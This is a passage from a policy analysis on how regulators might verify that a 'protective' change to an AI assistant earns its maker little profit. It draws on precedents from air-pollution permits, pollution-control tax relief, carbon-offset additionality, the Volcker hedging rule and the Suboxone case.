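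The company could also randomise only the doubtful cases. Most detectors produce a score, so the company could always give the new replies to people with high scores, never give them to people with low scores, and choose at random for those in between, where it is least clear that the new replies help. This protects the people who most obviously need help, but the experiment can't measure how many of them stay subscribed because of it.

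## Separating the change's effect from ordinary growth

Companies often release a protective change to everyone at once, which leaves no holdback group for comparison. Suppose the maker of the example assistant does this with its crisis detector, and the service grows from 100 million to 110 million users over the next year. At the usual average of $1 a month each, the new users bring in $120 million a year, and the company attributes all of it to ordinary growth. The margin is 0.1% of revenue, or $1.2 million, so the attribution has to be correct for at least 99% of that money.

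US air-pollution regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a factory changes its equipment and later pollutes more, they have to decide whether the change caused the increase. They measure emissions, not profit. Factories make most of these changes to earn money, which the rules allow. The precedent can therefore help determine what caused an increase, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify the absence of a commercial benefit.

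### Permits for modified plants

The Clean Air Act requires large new factories and power plants to get a permit before construction and to install strict pollution controls. Plants that already existed when Congress added this requirement in 1977 are exempt until they make a "modification", a physical or operational change that increases their emissions of a pollutant. A plant can save a lot of money by showing that a change won't increase its emissions.

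In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised the calculation. Most plants now compare their projected emissions after the change with their average emissions over any two consecutive years in the previous ten. If the increase is above the threshold for a pollutant, the plant generally needs a permit. States, environmental groups and companies all challenged the new rule. In *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld much of it but struck down or sent back three parts.

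The judges let plants keep the freedom to choose their own baseline years. A mill whose business has shrunk can pick its two busiest years, and a later return to that level won't count as an increase. EPA estimated that this would matter for about 3% of plants at most, and the judges deferred to that estimate although the data behind it were incomplete. An AI company with the same freedom could compare its usage after a change with an unusually busy earlier period, so a regulator would do better to set the baseline itself.

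### The exemption for pollution controls

The 2002 rule also exempted pollution-control projects that increased one pollutant while reducing another, as long as the net effect was good for the environment. Burning solvent fumes, for example, removes them but creates nitrogen oxides. EPA argued in its brief to the court that the exemption would encourage plants to adopt cleaner technology. The argument for exempting protective changes to AI systems is much the same.

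The D.C. Circuit struck down this exemption, and a 1992 version for electric utilities, because Congress had not authorised either. Installing pollution controls is a physical change, so it counts as a modification under the statute if it increases any pollutant. EPA argued that it would be absurd for Congress to discourage pollution controls. The judges disagreed because Congress could reasonably have thought that trade-offs between pollutants were hard to measure and wanted every significant increase reviewed. They did not find that the benefits of these projects were impossible to verify.

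The court also struck down an exemption for "Clean Units", equipment that already had state-of-the-art controls. The exemption would have let a plant change such equipment for ten years without a permit, even if its emissions rose. The judges held that Congress had based the permit requirement on the amount a plant actually emits, so EPA could not base it on the quality of the plant's controls instead. An AI regulator that wanted to exempt companies with good safety records would similarly need a statute that allowed it.

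The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator write the criteria for a substantial modification, which probably gives it a stronger legal basis than EPA had. But American courts no longer accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law just because it is reasonable, as they did in 2005. A legislature that wants an exemption for protective changes should write it into the statute.

Congress may yet do this for air pollution. The *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2026), which a U.S. House committee sent to the full House in April, would exempt changes "designed" to reduce pollution per unit of production, or to improve a plant's safety or reliability. EPA could still require a permit if it found that a higher hourly rate of emissions would harm health or the environment. Otherwise, a mill could cut its pollution per tonne of paper by 10%, produce 30% more paper,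 and emit 17% more pollution in total without a permit. The word "designed" would also make the purpose of a change matter, which it doesn't under the current definition of a modification.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

A plant may emit more after a change simply because customers want more of its product. The 2002 rule lets the plant leave such growth out of its projection on two conditions:

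1. The plant could already have handled the extra production during its baseline years.
2. The increase is unrelated to the change.

Suppose a paper mill ran at 70% of capacity in its baseline years and could have run at 90%. It replaces a worn machine and then runs at 95%. The 5 points above 90% fail the first condition because the old mill could not have produced that much. The other 20 points pass it, but they fail the second condition if the mill is running more because the new machine makes paper more cheaply.

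In 1998 EPA doubted that anyone could apply the second condition, because in a market economy a company could describe almost any rise in production as a response to demand. It changed its mind after companies gave examples where the distinction seemed clear, such as a product that becomes a fad, an accident at another supplier's factory, or the opening of a new market. Some commenters still thought demand and plant changes were inseparable. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, but it only had to decide whether the evidence supported EPA's choice, so its ruling is weak evidence that plants separate the two causes accurately in practice.

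For the example assistant, the first condition is easy to meet if it only concerns capacity. A paper mill is limited by its machines, but a chat service can usually rent more servers, so the old version could probably have served 110 million people. The condition is more useful if it also requires that the new customers would have accepted the old version. The school district that insisted on a crisis detector would not have accepted it, so the district's $2.4 million a year would count as a commercial benefit.

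The second condition requires an explanation for the rest of the growth. Suppose the company shows that 6 million people joined after it launched in new languages, and another 3 million joined while a competitor's service was down. These causes resemble the ones companies described to EPA, and a regulator could check the dates and places against sign-up records. That leaves about 1 million people, worth $12 million a year, whose reasons for joining nobody knows. If the detector attracted a tenth of them, it brought in $1.2 million, which is the whole margin. Some of the people who left the competitor may also have chosen this assistant over others because of the detector.

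The air rules use a much coarser margin. In an example the court used in a later case, the threshold was 40 tons a year. For a plant that emits 4,000 tons a year, that would be 1% of emissions, which is ten times the margin used here for the assistant. The two conditions could reasonably identify the main causes of a large rise, but they aren't precise enough to show that a change contributed almost nothing.

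### Records of the forecast

A plant projects its own emissions before it makes the change, so EPA has to be able to check the projection later. Under the 2002 rule, a plant that saw no "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase did not have to keep any records, including the data behind its projection. The previous rule required utilities to send regulators at least five years of emissions data to show that their projections were right.

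The D.C. Circuit sent this part of the rule back. Plants with no reasonable possibility of an increase would not need records if EPA could identify them, but EPA hadn't explained how it would. A plant could understate its emissions from malfunctions, or overstate how much growth was due to demand, and then conclude that it had nothing to record. EPA's lawyer said that inspectors could always request information. The judges replied that "even inherent authority depends on evidence", and a plant that had kept no records would have no evidence to give inspectors.

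In December 2007, EPA set a numerical trigger for recordkeeping. A plant must keep records if it projects an emissions increase of at least half the threshold, according to the Louisiana Law Blog. It must also keep them if the increase would reach that level with the growth it excluded as ordinary demand added back, according to a case summary by Midpage (2021). Suppose the threshold is 40 tons, and a plant projects an increase of 5 tons after excluding 100 tons as demand growth. The 5 tons alone would fall below the 20-ton trigger, but the total of 105 tons exceeds it, so the plant must keep records. The plants that rely most on the demand explanation therefore have to document it.

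New Jersey challenged the new rule as too easy to manipulate and lost by two votes to one, according to ELR's *New Jersey v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021). ACOEL (2021), a group of environmental lawyers, reports that the majority thought the second trigger dealt adequately with the risk of manipulation. The D.C. Circuit's opinion (2021) also lists some of the evidence that goes into a plant's projection, including the company's "highest projections of business activity" and its filings with regulators. Using this evidence makes it harder for a company to give investors an optimistic forecast and EPA a modest one.

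These triggers still apply in late 2026. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) is a proposal about when building work may start. The other permit rules on EPA's 2026 agenda, listed in *Good News on New Source Review* by the consultancy ALL4, don't concern demand growth or these triggers either.

In July 2025, however, EPA withdrew a proposal to tighten record-keeping for plants that offset emissions increases against decreases within one project. A year later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the offsetting in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* and held that record-keeping rules need not ensure perfect compliance. The court accepted EPA's view that penalties would deter plants from manipulating their figures.

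The court gave an example of how offsetting could hide an increase in emissions. A plant makes one change that adds 30 tons, another that adds 60 and a third that removes 25, and the threshold for further review is 40. If the plant treats the second and third changes as a single project, that project adds only 35 tons. The first change is also below the threshold, so the plant avoids further review although its emissions have risen by 65 tons. To prevent this, EPA advises that changes in one project should be "substantially related". Its guidance isn't binding, but the court noted that a plant could still face enforcement for stretching the definition of a project.

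The maker of the example assistant could use the same method with revenue by combining the memory feature, which earns $12 million a year, with a daily usage limit that loses $11 million, and reporting a gain of $1 million, just below the margin. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a separate forecast for each change the company can release on its own.

The 2007 triggers would require almost every growing AI company to keep records. If the company forecasts that the crisis detector will earn nothing but excludes $120 million as ordinary growth, that amount is far over half the margin, and the company must document its reasoning. This seems reasonable, since the forecast is easy to keep. The company could file it before release, with the expected growth and its causes, and report actual usage every few months. The detector could still reach users immediately.

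### A cap on the whole plant

The 2002 rule also lets a plant avoid the question of cause by accepting a cap on its total emissions of a pollutant, equal to its baseline plus a small margin. For ten years, the plant can then make any changes without this kind of review, as long as the total stays under the cap. It must monitor its emissions, keep a running twelve-month total and report to the regulator twice a year. Nobody has to decide whether a rise came from a new machine or a busy year, and small increases that would each escape review count towards the total.

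The D.C. Circuit upheld the caps, relying partly on six pilot projects. Emissions at those plants fell to between 27% and 83% below their caps. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the pilots had terms under ten years and used more recent baselines. A plant that sets its cap from busier years may be able to grow without cleaning up anything.

A similar cap on revenue would not work well for the example assistant. At 10% growth a year, revenue rises by 0.1% in about four days, so a cap that tight would soon disqualify the company regardless of what its safety changes did. If the regulator allowed for growth by setting the cap 15% above current revenue, the company could grow 10% in a year and still add $60 million from other sources without exceeding it. It could add five upgrades as lucrative as the memory feature and file them all as protective.

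Emission caps also depend on plants being willing to cut pollution in one place to make room for it in another, and no company wants to cut revenue to make room for revenue elsewhere. A cap makes more sense for something the regulator wants to limit anyway. The regulator could cap the computing power a company uses for all training, or the number of unsafe replies to people in crisis. The company could then make changes freely under the cap, and the regulator would not need to know whether any of them made money.

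### Comparisons without random assignment

If the regulator does need to know, it can estimate statistically how much the service would have grown without the change. The simplest method extends the earlier trend. Suppose the assistant gained 800,000 users a month in the year before the detector. At that pace, it would have gained 9.6 million over the next year. It actually gained 10 million, so the estimated effect is 400,000 users, or $4.8 million a year.

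This assumes that the old trend would have continued. If growth would have sped up to 850,000 a month anyway, the detector left the company with 200,000 fewer users than it would have had. A small error in the projected trend is enough to change the estimated effect from a gain to a loss.

A second method, difference-in-differences, compares growth with growth somewhere that did not receive the change:

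effect = growth with the change − growth without the change

Suppose the company releases the detector in Canada a year before Australia. Over that year, the number of users rises by 10% in Canada, from 4 million to 4.4 million, and by 9% in Australia. The detector's estimated effect is the difference, 1 percentage point, or 40,000 Canadian users. This method removes the effect of anything that influences both countries equally, such as a better model or a shared school holiday. It assumes that both countries would have grown at the same rate without the detector.

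The regulator can test this assumption on earlier years, but only roughly. If the two growth rates usually differed by 2 percentage points in one direction or the other, a gap of 1 point could easily be chance, and the regulator couldn't rule out an effect of 0.1%. Having millions of users in each country doesn't solve this, because a local news story or a competitor's campaign can affect a whole country at once.

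When a company releases a change everywhere, the regulator would have to compare the assistant with other companies' products, but users who switch from those products to the assistant distort the result. If the detector draws 1 million people from a competitor of the same size, the comparison adds the competitor's loss to the assistant's gain and gives an effect of 2 million, twice the true figure.

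No single product is likely to match the assistant closely, so the regulator could compare it with a weighted mix of products, which economists call a synthetic control. For example, a mix of 50% of one service, 30% of another and 20% of a third might closely match the assistant's growth over the two years before the detector's release. Any gap that opens after the release is the estimated effect of the change. This assumes that the mix would have kept matching the assistant without the change, and that the change did not affect the services in the mix.

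The regulator can see how reliable the composite is by repeating the exercise for products that made no such change. If their gaps are typically 3%, a gap of 1% for the assistant is unremarkable. But gaps of that size could hide an effect worth tens of millions of dollars.

Frequent AI releases make all these assumptions harder to defend. If the assistant's maker releases something every two weeks, the year after the detector's launch will include about 25 other changes, any of which could have altered the trend. The regulator could look at only the first month, but would then miss customers who join later. Competitors release new models on their own schedules, so a comparison product may gain or lose customers for reasons unrelated to the detector. A composite has to be matched to the assistant over a long history, but a chatbot that has since gained voice, memory and shopping may no longer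 attract the same people for the same reasons.

Regulators would also lack good data, because companies publish user numbers irregularly and count them differently. Regulators could require every large provider to report user numbers monthly, using the same definition. They could also require each company to name its comparison products before the release, so that it can't choose the most favourable ones afterwards.

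Comparisons within one service avoid some of these problems. Suppose the assistant's maker limits users under 18 to two hours of chat a day. The regulator could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who get the same model updates and hear about the same competitors. This assumes that the two groups' usage would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. The comparison may fail in the months when many 18-year-olds leave school, or if 17-year-olds avoid the limit by lying about their age. It would also miss any parents who subscribe because they approve of the limit.

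## Subtracting the profit instead of requiring none

Some tax and subsidy rules for pollution control allow a protective investment to earn money, but give relief only for the cost left after subtracting its estimated earnings. This approach, called apportionment, tolerates larger errors than a ban on commercial benefit does, but the company usually supplies the figures.

### Faster write-offs for pollution equipment

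*§ 169* of the US Internal Revenue Code lets a company deduct the cost of certified pollution-control equipment over 60 months instead of the equipment's normal life. The plant must have been running before 1976, although since 2005 newer coal-fired power plants have qualified for an 84-month version. Suppose a company would normally write off a $10 million filter evenly over 15 years. At a 21% tax rate, it instead saves $420,000 a year for five years rather than $140,000 a year for fifteen. The total is $2.1 million either way, so the relief amounts to an interest-free loan, as the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Five-Year Amortization of Pollution Control Facilities* points out.

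The law limits commercial benefit in two ways. First, the equipment must not significantly increase the plant's output or capacity, extend its life or reduce its operating costs. EPA's *Certification of Facilities* defines "significantly" as more than 5%, measured on the part of the plant most directly connected to the equipment. The company supplies the percentage and explains the calculation. If EPA's regional office disagrees with the figure, it should certify the equipment anyway and leave the decision to the Treasury.

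A 5% limit is easier to apply than the 0.1% margin used earlier for the example assistant, but it allows much larger gains. Five percent of the assistant's revenue is $60 million a year, so the memory feature, which brings in $12 million, would pass easily.

The second limit concerns profit from materials the equipment recovers. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amortizable basis* (2014), a company spends $400,000 on a facility and expects $80,000 in profit over 20 years from selling recovered waste. Because the profit is a fifth of the cost, the amount eligible for the faster write-off falls by a fifth. Some other adjustments also apply.

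When the company claims the relief, it estimates this profit by subtracting running and selling costs from expected sales. According to the Internal Revenue Service's *Definitions*, the government does not revise the estimate if prices or costs later change unexpectedly. This gives the company certainty, but also an incentive to forecast a low profit.

The estimate also leaves out any savings from reusing the waste. If two factories install the same equipment and recover the same solvent, the one that sells the solvent loses part of its relief. The one that reuses it in production may benefit just as much, but it has no solvent sales for an official to count, so it loses no relief unless its operating costs fall by more than 5%.

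Equipment that does more than control pollution can also qualify. If a machine costs $100,000 and EPA certifies that $30,000 is for reducing water pollution, only the $30,000 counts. EPA's *Appendix A to Part 20* explains that excluding such machines might push companies towards "less efficient single-function facilities". The same argument applies to AI. A company that could get relief only for a purely protective feature might build a separate crisis detector even if improving the main model would protect more people.

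EPA doesn't count a company's general revenue as profit from the equipment, because then "no profitable firm would ever be eligible". It also generally finds no profit when customers use a facility at no extra charge as part of a package of services. By that logic, a crisis detector included in a $20 subscription would count as earning no profit, however many people subscribed because of it. The tax rule depends on there being a separate product with a price, and most safety features don't have one.

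### The Texas formula

Texas exempts pollution-control equipment from property tax and has a formula for equipment that also helps production. The Texas Administrative Code's *30 TAC §17.17(b)(1)* gives it as follows, with the terms renamed here:

exempt share = (capacity factor × new cost − comparison cost − by-product profit) ÷ new cost

The comparison cost is the price of similar equipment without the pollution control. The capacity factor prevents a company from claiming an exemption for expansion. If the new equipment can handle 150 tons a year and the old equipment handled 100, the factor is 100 ÷ 150, or about 67%.

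The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Property Tax Exemptions for Pollution Control Property* (2017), a draft guide, works through this case for a $20 million dust collector with a comparison cost of $5 million. The company sells the dust for $50,000 a year more than it costs to produce, which over ten years is worth about $307,000 today at an interest rate of 10%. The exempt share is therefore (0.67 × 20 − 5 − 0.307) ÷ 20, or about 40%. The expansion and the comparison cost reduce this share far more than the dust sales do.

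The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Tax Relief for Property Used for Environmental Protection*, which adopts amendments proposed in September 2025, keeps this formula and the 10% rate. If the result is zero or negative, the equipment gets no exemption. Texas is stricter than the federal rule about reuse because it counts recovered material that the company uses in its own manufacturing, even at another plant.

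The formula's main weakness became clear in a dispute over heat recovery steam generators. These devices use the waste heat from a gas turbine to make more electricity, so a power plant sells more and pollutes less per unit. In 2007 the Texas legislature put them on a list of pollution-control devices, and for a time companies could propose their own methods of calculating the exempt share. The Texas Court of Appeals' *Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, Inc. v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality* (2017) reports that on a single day in May 2008, the Commission's executive director used the applicants' own methods to approve 25 applications, all at 100%, though he refused relief for the attached steam turbines. County tax appraisers appealed some of the approvals, and in 2009 the legislature required the same standards for everyone.

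A standard formula did not end the disagreement, because companies still chose its inputs. Brazos Electric, a power cooperative, applied for exemptions at two plants and calculated exempt shares of 60.73% and 74.66%. The Commission's executive director used the same formula for the same equipment and got −82.55% and −277.5%, as Justice Lehrmann recounts in *Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, Inc. v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality*, the Texas Supreme Court's 2019 decision.

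Brazos Electric and the executive director disagreed mainly about which cost to compare the device's cost against. Brazos Electric argued that without the device it would have needed only a $150,000 pipe to carry away the exhaust. The executive director used the cost of a new boiler that could make the same amount of steam. Either comparison is reasonable, depending on whether the plant would otherwise give up the extra electricity or make the steam another way.

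The court ruled for Brazos Electric without choosing between them. The legislature had already decided that these devices were at least partly for pollution control, so the Commission had to give them a percentage above zero. The Commission's current rules refer to a fixed partial percentage for heat recovery steam generators. A fixed percentage will be wrong for many plants, but it leaves companies much less to argue about.

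An AI regulator could also publish a table of common safety features with a fixed share for each, and reserve the calculation for unusual ones. Texas charges an application fee of $150 for equipment on its standard list and $2,500 for a partial exemption. A table would be harder to maintain for AI, because the commercial value of a feature such as an age check depends on what else the company plans to sell.

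### European aid for the extra cost

The European Union limits how much governments can subsidise companies but allows some aid for environmental protection. Under the European Commission's 2022 guidelines on state aid for climate, environmental protection and energy, the aid should generally cover no more than the net extra cost of the cleaner project. This is the difference in value to the company between the cleaner project and what it would probably do without aid, counting costs and revenues over the life of each.

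Suppose a glassmaker could buy an ordinary furnace for €20 million or a cleaner one for €30 million that saves €4 million in fuel over its life. The net extra cost of the cleaner furnace is €6 million. But if the glassmaker says it would otherwise have kept its old furnace for another 20 years, the extra cost might come to €26 million. The company knows far better than the government which alternative is realistic, and it gains by naming the cheapest.

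The guidelines reduce this problem by also allowing competitive bidding. If several companies compete for a limited amount of aid, one that exaggerates its costs may lose to one that asks for less. When future revenues are very uncertain, the government can recover part of the aid if the project is more profitable than expected. A company must normally apply before it starts work, since a project already under way evidently didn't need the aid.

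Recovering excess aid would transfer fairly easily to AI if the relief were money or computing power. Bidding would be harder to use for faster review, because companies that want a quick decision aren't competing for a fixed sum.

### Carbon credits and the investment test

The European rules are meant to establish that a project needs the aid, whereas a Texas factory can get its exemption for equipment that the law already requires. Additionality matters even more for carbon offsets, because the buyer uses the credit to justify its own emissions. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, its credits let someone else pollute more without reducing pollution anywhere.

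The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, is the largest test of whether officials can verify such claims. It let projects in developing countries sell credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide, to companies and governments in richer ones. Developers often had to pass an investment test, which works as follows:

1. The developer forecasts the project's costs and income without credits.
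2. It calculates the rate of return.
3. It compares this with a benchmark, the return investors would normally require.
4. If the return is below the benchmark, the developer can argue that nobody would build the project without credits.

Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million and earns $12 million a year for 20 years, after running costs. Its return is about 10.3%. If the benchmark is 10%, the project fails the test because investors would build it anyway. But if the developer forecasts slightly weaker winds and higher repair costs, the projected income falls to $10.6 million a year, the projected return falls to about 8.5%, and the project passes.

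The mechanism's rules required developers to check whether their conclusion still held if the main inputs changed by at least 10% in either direction. That check would not catch this developer, because the return would still be only about 9.9% if income were 10% higher than forecast. The developer could also argue for a higher benchmark by describing the project as risky.

The size of the credit income is another reason to doubt the forecast. If credits bring in $500,000 a year, the return rises from 8.5% to about 9.2%, still below the 10% benchmark. A developer who builds the wind farm anyway is probably either willing to accept less than 10% or expecting more income than it declared.

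### How many credits were additional

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested additionality without relying on developers' forecasts. They collected data on the locations and characteristics of 1,350 wind farms in India, some of which received credits, and looked for farms with credits that should have been more profitable than others built without them. If investors built the less profitable farm without credits, they would very likely have built the more profitable one without credits too.

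By this method, at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that would very likely have been built anyway. The estimate is a minimum because a project can be non-additional even when there is no less profitable project nearby to compare it with. The main weakness is that investors differ. A company that borrows cheaply may build on a site that others would reject, so another company might still have needed credits to build on the better site next door. Even so, the comparison is more convincing than the investment test because it relies on what investors did rather than what applicants predicted.

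*How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan et al., 2016), a broader study by Germany's Öko-Institut for the European Commission, was harsher. It examined the mechanism's rules and the economics of each main project type, and concluded that 85% of the projects covered, and 73% of the credits those projects could supply from 2013 to 2020, had a low likelihood of representing real reductions that were not overestimated. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits had a high likelihood.

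These percentages are judgements about types of project, so they don't show that 85% of individual projects would have happened anyway. They also combine two problems, since a project can be additional and still have its emissions cuts overstated. The two studies are hard to compare directly, but both suggest that the official checks let through a large share of doubtful claims.

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined earlier studies covering more kinds of project, which together had issued nearly a billion tonnes of credits. They estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. Results ranged from 68% for destroying HFC-23, a potent industrial greenhouse gas, to no statistically significant reduction for wind power in China. Factories had little financial reason to destroy HFC-23 without credits, whereas a wind farm also earns money by selling electricity.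 Additionality seems easiest to establish where the protective action earns almost nothing by itself.

Defenders of the mechanism can fairly reply that a stricter test would have rejected some projects that needed the money, and that early wind farms may have made later ones cheaper. The second point is important for technology, but buyers paid for a different benefit.

Reforms since then have mostly narrowed the range of eligible projects. Verra, which runs the largest voluntary credit programme, stopped accepting most new grid-connected renewable projects outside the least developed countries. In August 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market refused its quality label to eight renewable energy methods because their additionality tests were not rigorous enough. Those methods covered about 236 million unused credits. The Paris Agreement's replacement for the Kyoto mechanism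 also requires developers to measure reductions from a baseline below business as usual, which leaves some room for error.

An AI regulator could use the same method as the study of Indian wind farms. If several smaller chat services with less to gain from a crisis detector added one through ordinary review, that would be evidence that the example assistant's maker would have added one without an exemption. The regulator would need enough similar companies to compare, and would have to account for lawsuits or public pressure that affected only some of them.

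### A feature that costs $8 million and brings in $3 million

Suppose the maker of the example assistant expands its crisis detector into a service with trained counsellors on call. The service costs $8 million a year and brings in $3 million from subscribers who would otherwise have left. It fails a rule that allows no commercial benefit but passes a net-cost rule, because the company still loses $5 million a year. Under apportionment, $5 million of the $8 million, or 62.5%, counts as protection.

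These results assume that the company reports its figures honestly. It controls three of them, and the table shows what happens if it misstates them one at a time.

| Figure | How the company could shade it | Protective share | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the service | Adds $2 million for servers and staff it would have paid for anyway | 70% instead of 62.5% | Server logs, staff records and the previous year's budget |
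| Commercial gain | Counts only subscribers kept in the first few months, worth $1 million | 87.5% instead of 62.5% | A holdback group and forecasts made for other purposes |
| Cost of the alternative | Omits a $2 million keyword filter it would otherwise have built | 62.5% instead of 37.5% | Earlier product plans and what similar companies built |

If the company did all three, it would report a cost of $10 million and a gain of $1 million, for a protective share of 90% instead of the true 37.5%. Each claim is defensible enough that the company might believe it. The cost of the alternative is the hardest to check, as it was in Texas, because the company never built the alternative.

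The company can also choose how to value future income. Suppose the service costs $20 million to build and then brings in $3 million a year for ten years after running costs. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth about $18.4 million today, so 8% of the cost counts as protection. At 20%, the income is worth about $12.6 million, and the protective share rises to 37%. Texas removes this choice by setting the rate itself. An AI regulator could do the same, and could also set the number of years and the method for dividing shared server costs.

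The choice of rule affects how much a company gains by slightly misstating its figures. Suppose a feature costs $8 million and brings in $8.1 million. Under a net-cost rule, hiding $200,000 of that income turns a fail into a pass. Under apportionment, it raises the protective share from zero to just over 1%. A company far from the net-cost threshold therefore has little reason to misstate its figures, while under apportionment almost every company gains a little by doing so.

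Apportionment also requires relief that can be divided. A regulator can waive 62.5% of a fee, or exempt from a cap 62.5% of the computing power used to train a safety feature. It can't sensibly give a feature 62.5% of a safety review, because the commercial and protective parts run on the same code and reach the same users. When a regulator is deciding whether to review a change, the calculation could at most help set how soon the review happens or how much evidence the company must file first.

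## Judging purpose from records and incentives

A regulator that can't measure what a change earned could instead ask why the company made it. US bank supervisors have to ask this kind of question under the Volcker rule, which comes from a 2010 law. The rule bars banks from trading for their own profit but exempts trades that reduce their risks.

### How the hedging exemption works

A hedge is a trade that reduces a risk a bank already has. Suppose a bank has lent an airline $100 million. For a yearly fee, it buys a contract that pays $100 million if the airline defaults, so a gain on the contract would offset a loss on the loan. A bank that had lent the airline nothing could buy the same contract to bet that the airline will default. Supervisors can't tell a hedge from a bet by the contract alone, so they have to look at what else the bank holds and how it decided to make the trade.

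The conditions for banks with the largest trading operations are in eCFR's *Permitted risk-mitigating hedging activities*, part of a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations:

1. **Identified risk.** The bank must design the hedge to reduce one or more specific risks in positions it can name. A general worry about the economy isn't enough.
2. **Analysis at the outset.** The bank analyses and independently tests whether hedges of this type can reasonably be expected to reduce the risk. Its written policies list the instruments each trading desk may use, and limit the size of positions and how long the desk may hold them.
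3. **No new risk.** The hedge must not create a significant new risk at the start unless the bank hedges that too.
4. **Continuing review.** The bank monitors the hedge and adjusts it as the risk changes.
5. **Records.** If a hedge is unusual, for example because one desk is hedging another desk's positions, the bank must write down the risk, the strategy and the responsible desk when it makes the trade. It keeps these records for at least five years.
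6. **Pay.** The bank must not design traders' pay to reward the speculation that the rule prohibits.

A hedge can meet all of these conditions and still make money. The exemption covers trades "designed to reduce the specific risks" of the bank's positions, which is looser than a sole-purpose test, and most of the conditions concern whether the trade fits the risk. If the bank in the example buys $300 million of protection on its $100 million loan, the extra $200 million is a bet on the airline's failure. A supervisor can tell this from the two amounts, without knowing what the trader was thinking.

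An AI regulator could likewise compare a change with the harm it is meant to reduce. The example assistant's crisis detector changes replies for 0.5% of users, a fifth of whom are in crisis, so protection explains most of its design. The memory feature, which the company also filed as protective, stores the conversations of all 100 million users to notice when 100,000 of them are in trouble, so protection explains very little of its design.

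### The London Whale

The best-known case of a supposed hedge happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, before the rule took effect. A US Senate subcommittee investigated it and published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in 2013. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up a portfolio of contracts whose value depended on companies' creditworthiness. The bank described the portfolio as protection against losses if many borrowers defaulted in a downturn.

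In 2011 the net amount of debt covered by the portfolio's contracts grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. Late that year, a bet on corporate defaults earned about $400 million. Management then told the office to reduce the portfolio's risk as measured by bank capital rules. Closing positions would have been expensive, so the traders instead bought large amounts of contracts that gained value when companies' credit improved. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale.

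The new contracts also meant that the portfolio would lose money if companies' credit worsened, as the bank's loans would, so it added to the risk it was supposed to offset. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The traders concealed some of the early losses by valuing their positions too favourably.

The Senate investigators found that the bank had not identified the assets it was hedging or tested whether the portfolio offset their risks, although it had documented its other hedges much better. The traders' pay history suggested that the bank rewarded profit and risk-taking more than good risk management. The portfolio would therefore have had difficulty meeting the first, second, fifth and sixth conditions of the later rule, and it would have failed the fourth after the traders changed its direction.

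This is good evidence that records and pay can expose a false hedge, but the investigators had advantages that a regulator reviewing a new product would lack. They could compel testimony, had about 90,000 documents, and already knew about the loss. The bank's own supervisors, who had much of the responsibility for watching these trades, missed the problem until newspapers reported it.

### What the 2019 revision removed

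The five agencies that enforce the Volcker rule loosened its hedging conditions in 2019. Their explanation, published by one of them, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes three main changes.

First, banks no longer have to use correlation analysis, which checks whether a hedge tends to gain value when the hedged position loses it. They must still analyse the hedge but can choose the method. Banks had complained that the requirement caused delays, costs and uncertainty. One critic replied that correlation analysis was the main way most banks made sure that a hedge offset a risk. The agencies answered that, if so, banks could be expected to keep using it.

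Second, the agencies dropped the requirement that a hedge "demonstrably" reduce risk. An unexpected market change can ruin a sensible hedge, and the agencies thought some banks were avoiding useful hedges for fear of breaking the rule. They also said the statute requires only that hedges be designed to reduce risk. The same critic called this a repudiation of the statute, which the critic read as requiring a demonstration.

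Third, the agencies reduced the paperwork. The conditions on compliance programmes, records and pay now apply only to banks with "significant" trading, meaning at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019). Even those banks can skip the special records if they use a pre-approved type of instrument and stay within pre-approved limits. According to a summary by the OCC (2019), another of the agencies, the chief executives of these banks must still attest to their compliance programmes, but those of other banks no longer have to. The hedging section had not changed again by June 2026.

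The second change, which matters most for AI, made the exemption depend more on what the bank intended and less on what the hedge achieved, because a bank can't guarantee results in a market it doesn't control. A company has more control over a safety feature. The example assistant's maker can test the crisis detector on a fixed set of conversations before release and every month afterward, so an AI regulator could reasonably keep the word "demonstrably". The regulator could also copy the pre-approved list, so that companies could patch a login system or add a helpline number without a written explanation of their motives.

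A regulator can also enforce a duty to keep records without proving why anyone made a trade. In 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million for gaps in its Volcker compliance programme without having to show that any particular trade was speculative.

### Suboxone and child safety

Volcker supervisors judge a continuous stream of trades, but American authorities in the case of Suboxone, a drug for opioid addiction, had to judge a single decision that a company had described as protective.

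Suboxone tablets went on sale in the United States in 2002. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the maker, a subsidiary of Reckitt Benckiser now called Indivior, was due to lose its exclusive rights in 2009 and expected cheaper generic tablets to follow. It developed a patented film that dissolves in the mouth and worked to move patients to it. In September 2012 it announced that it would withdraw the tablets because children were swallowing them by accident. It also petitioned the FDA, claiming that it was withdrawing the tablets for safety reasons. According to the FTC, the company used the petition to ask the agency to reject any application for generic tablets.

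The FDA denied the petition in February 2013 and approved generic tablets. It noted that the company's announcement coincided closely with the expected arrival of generics, and referred the matter to the FTC. It did not need to establish the company's motive, because the evidence about children did not justify keeping other companies' tablets off the market.

The FTC accused both companies of misrepresenting the film as safer in order to keep patients away from generics, and called the petition meritless. FDAnews' *FTC Distributes Nearly $60 Million From Suboxone Settlements* reports that Reckitt settled for $50 million in July 2019 and Indivior for $10 million a year later.

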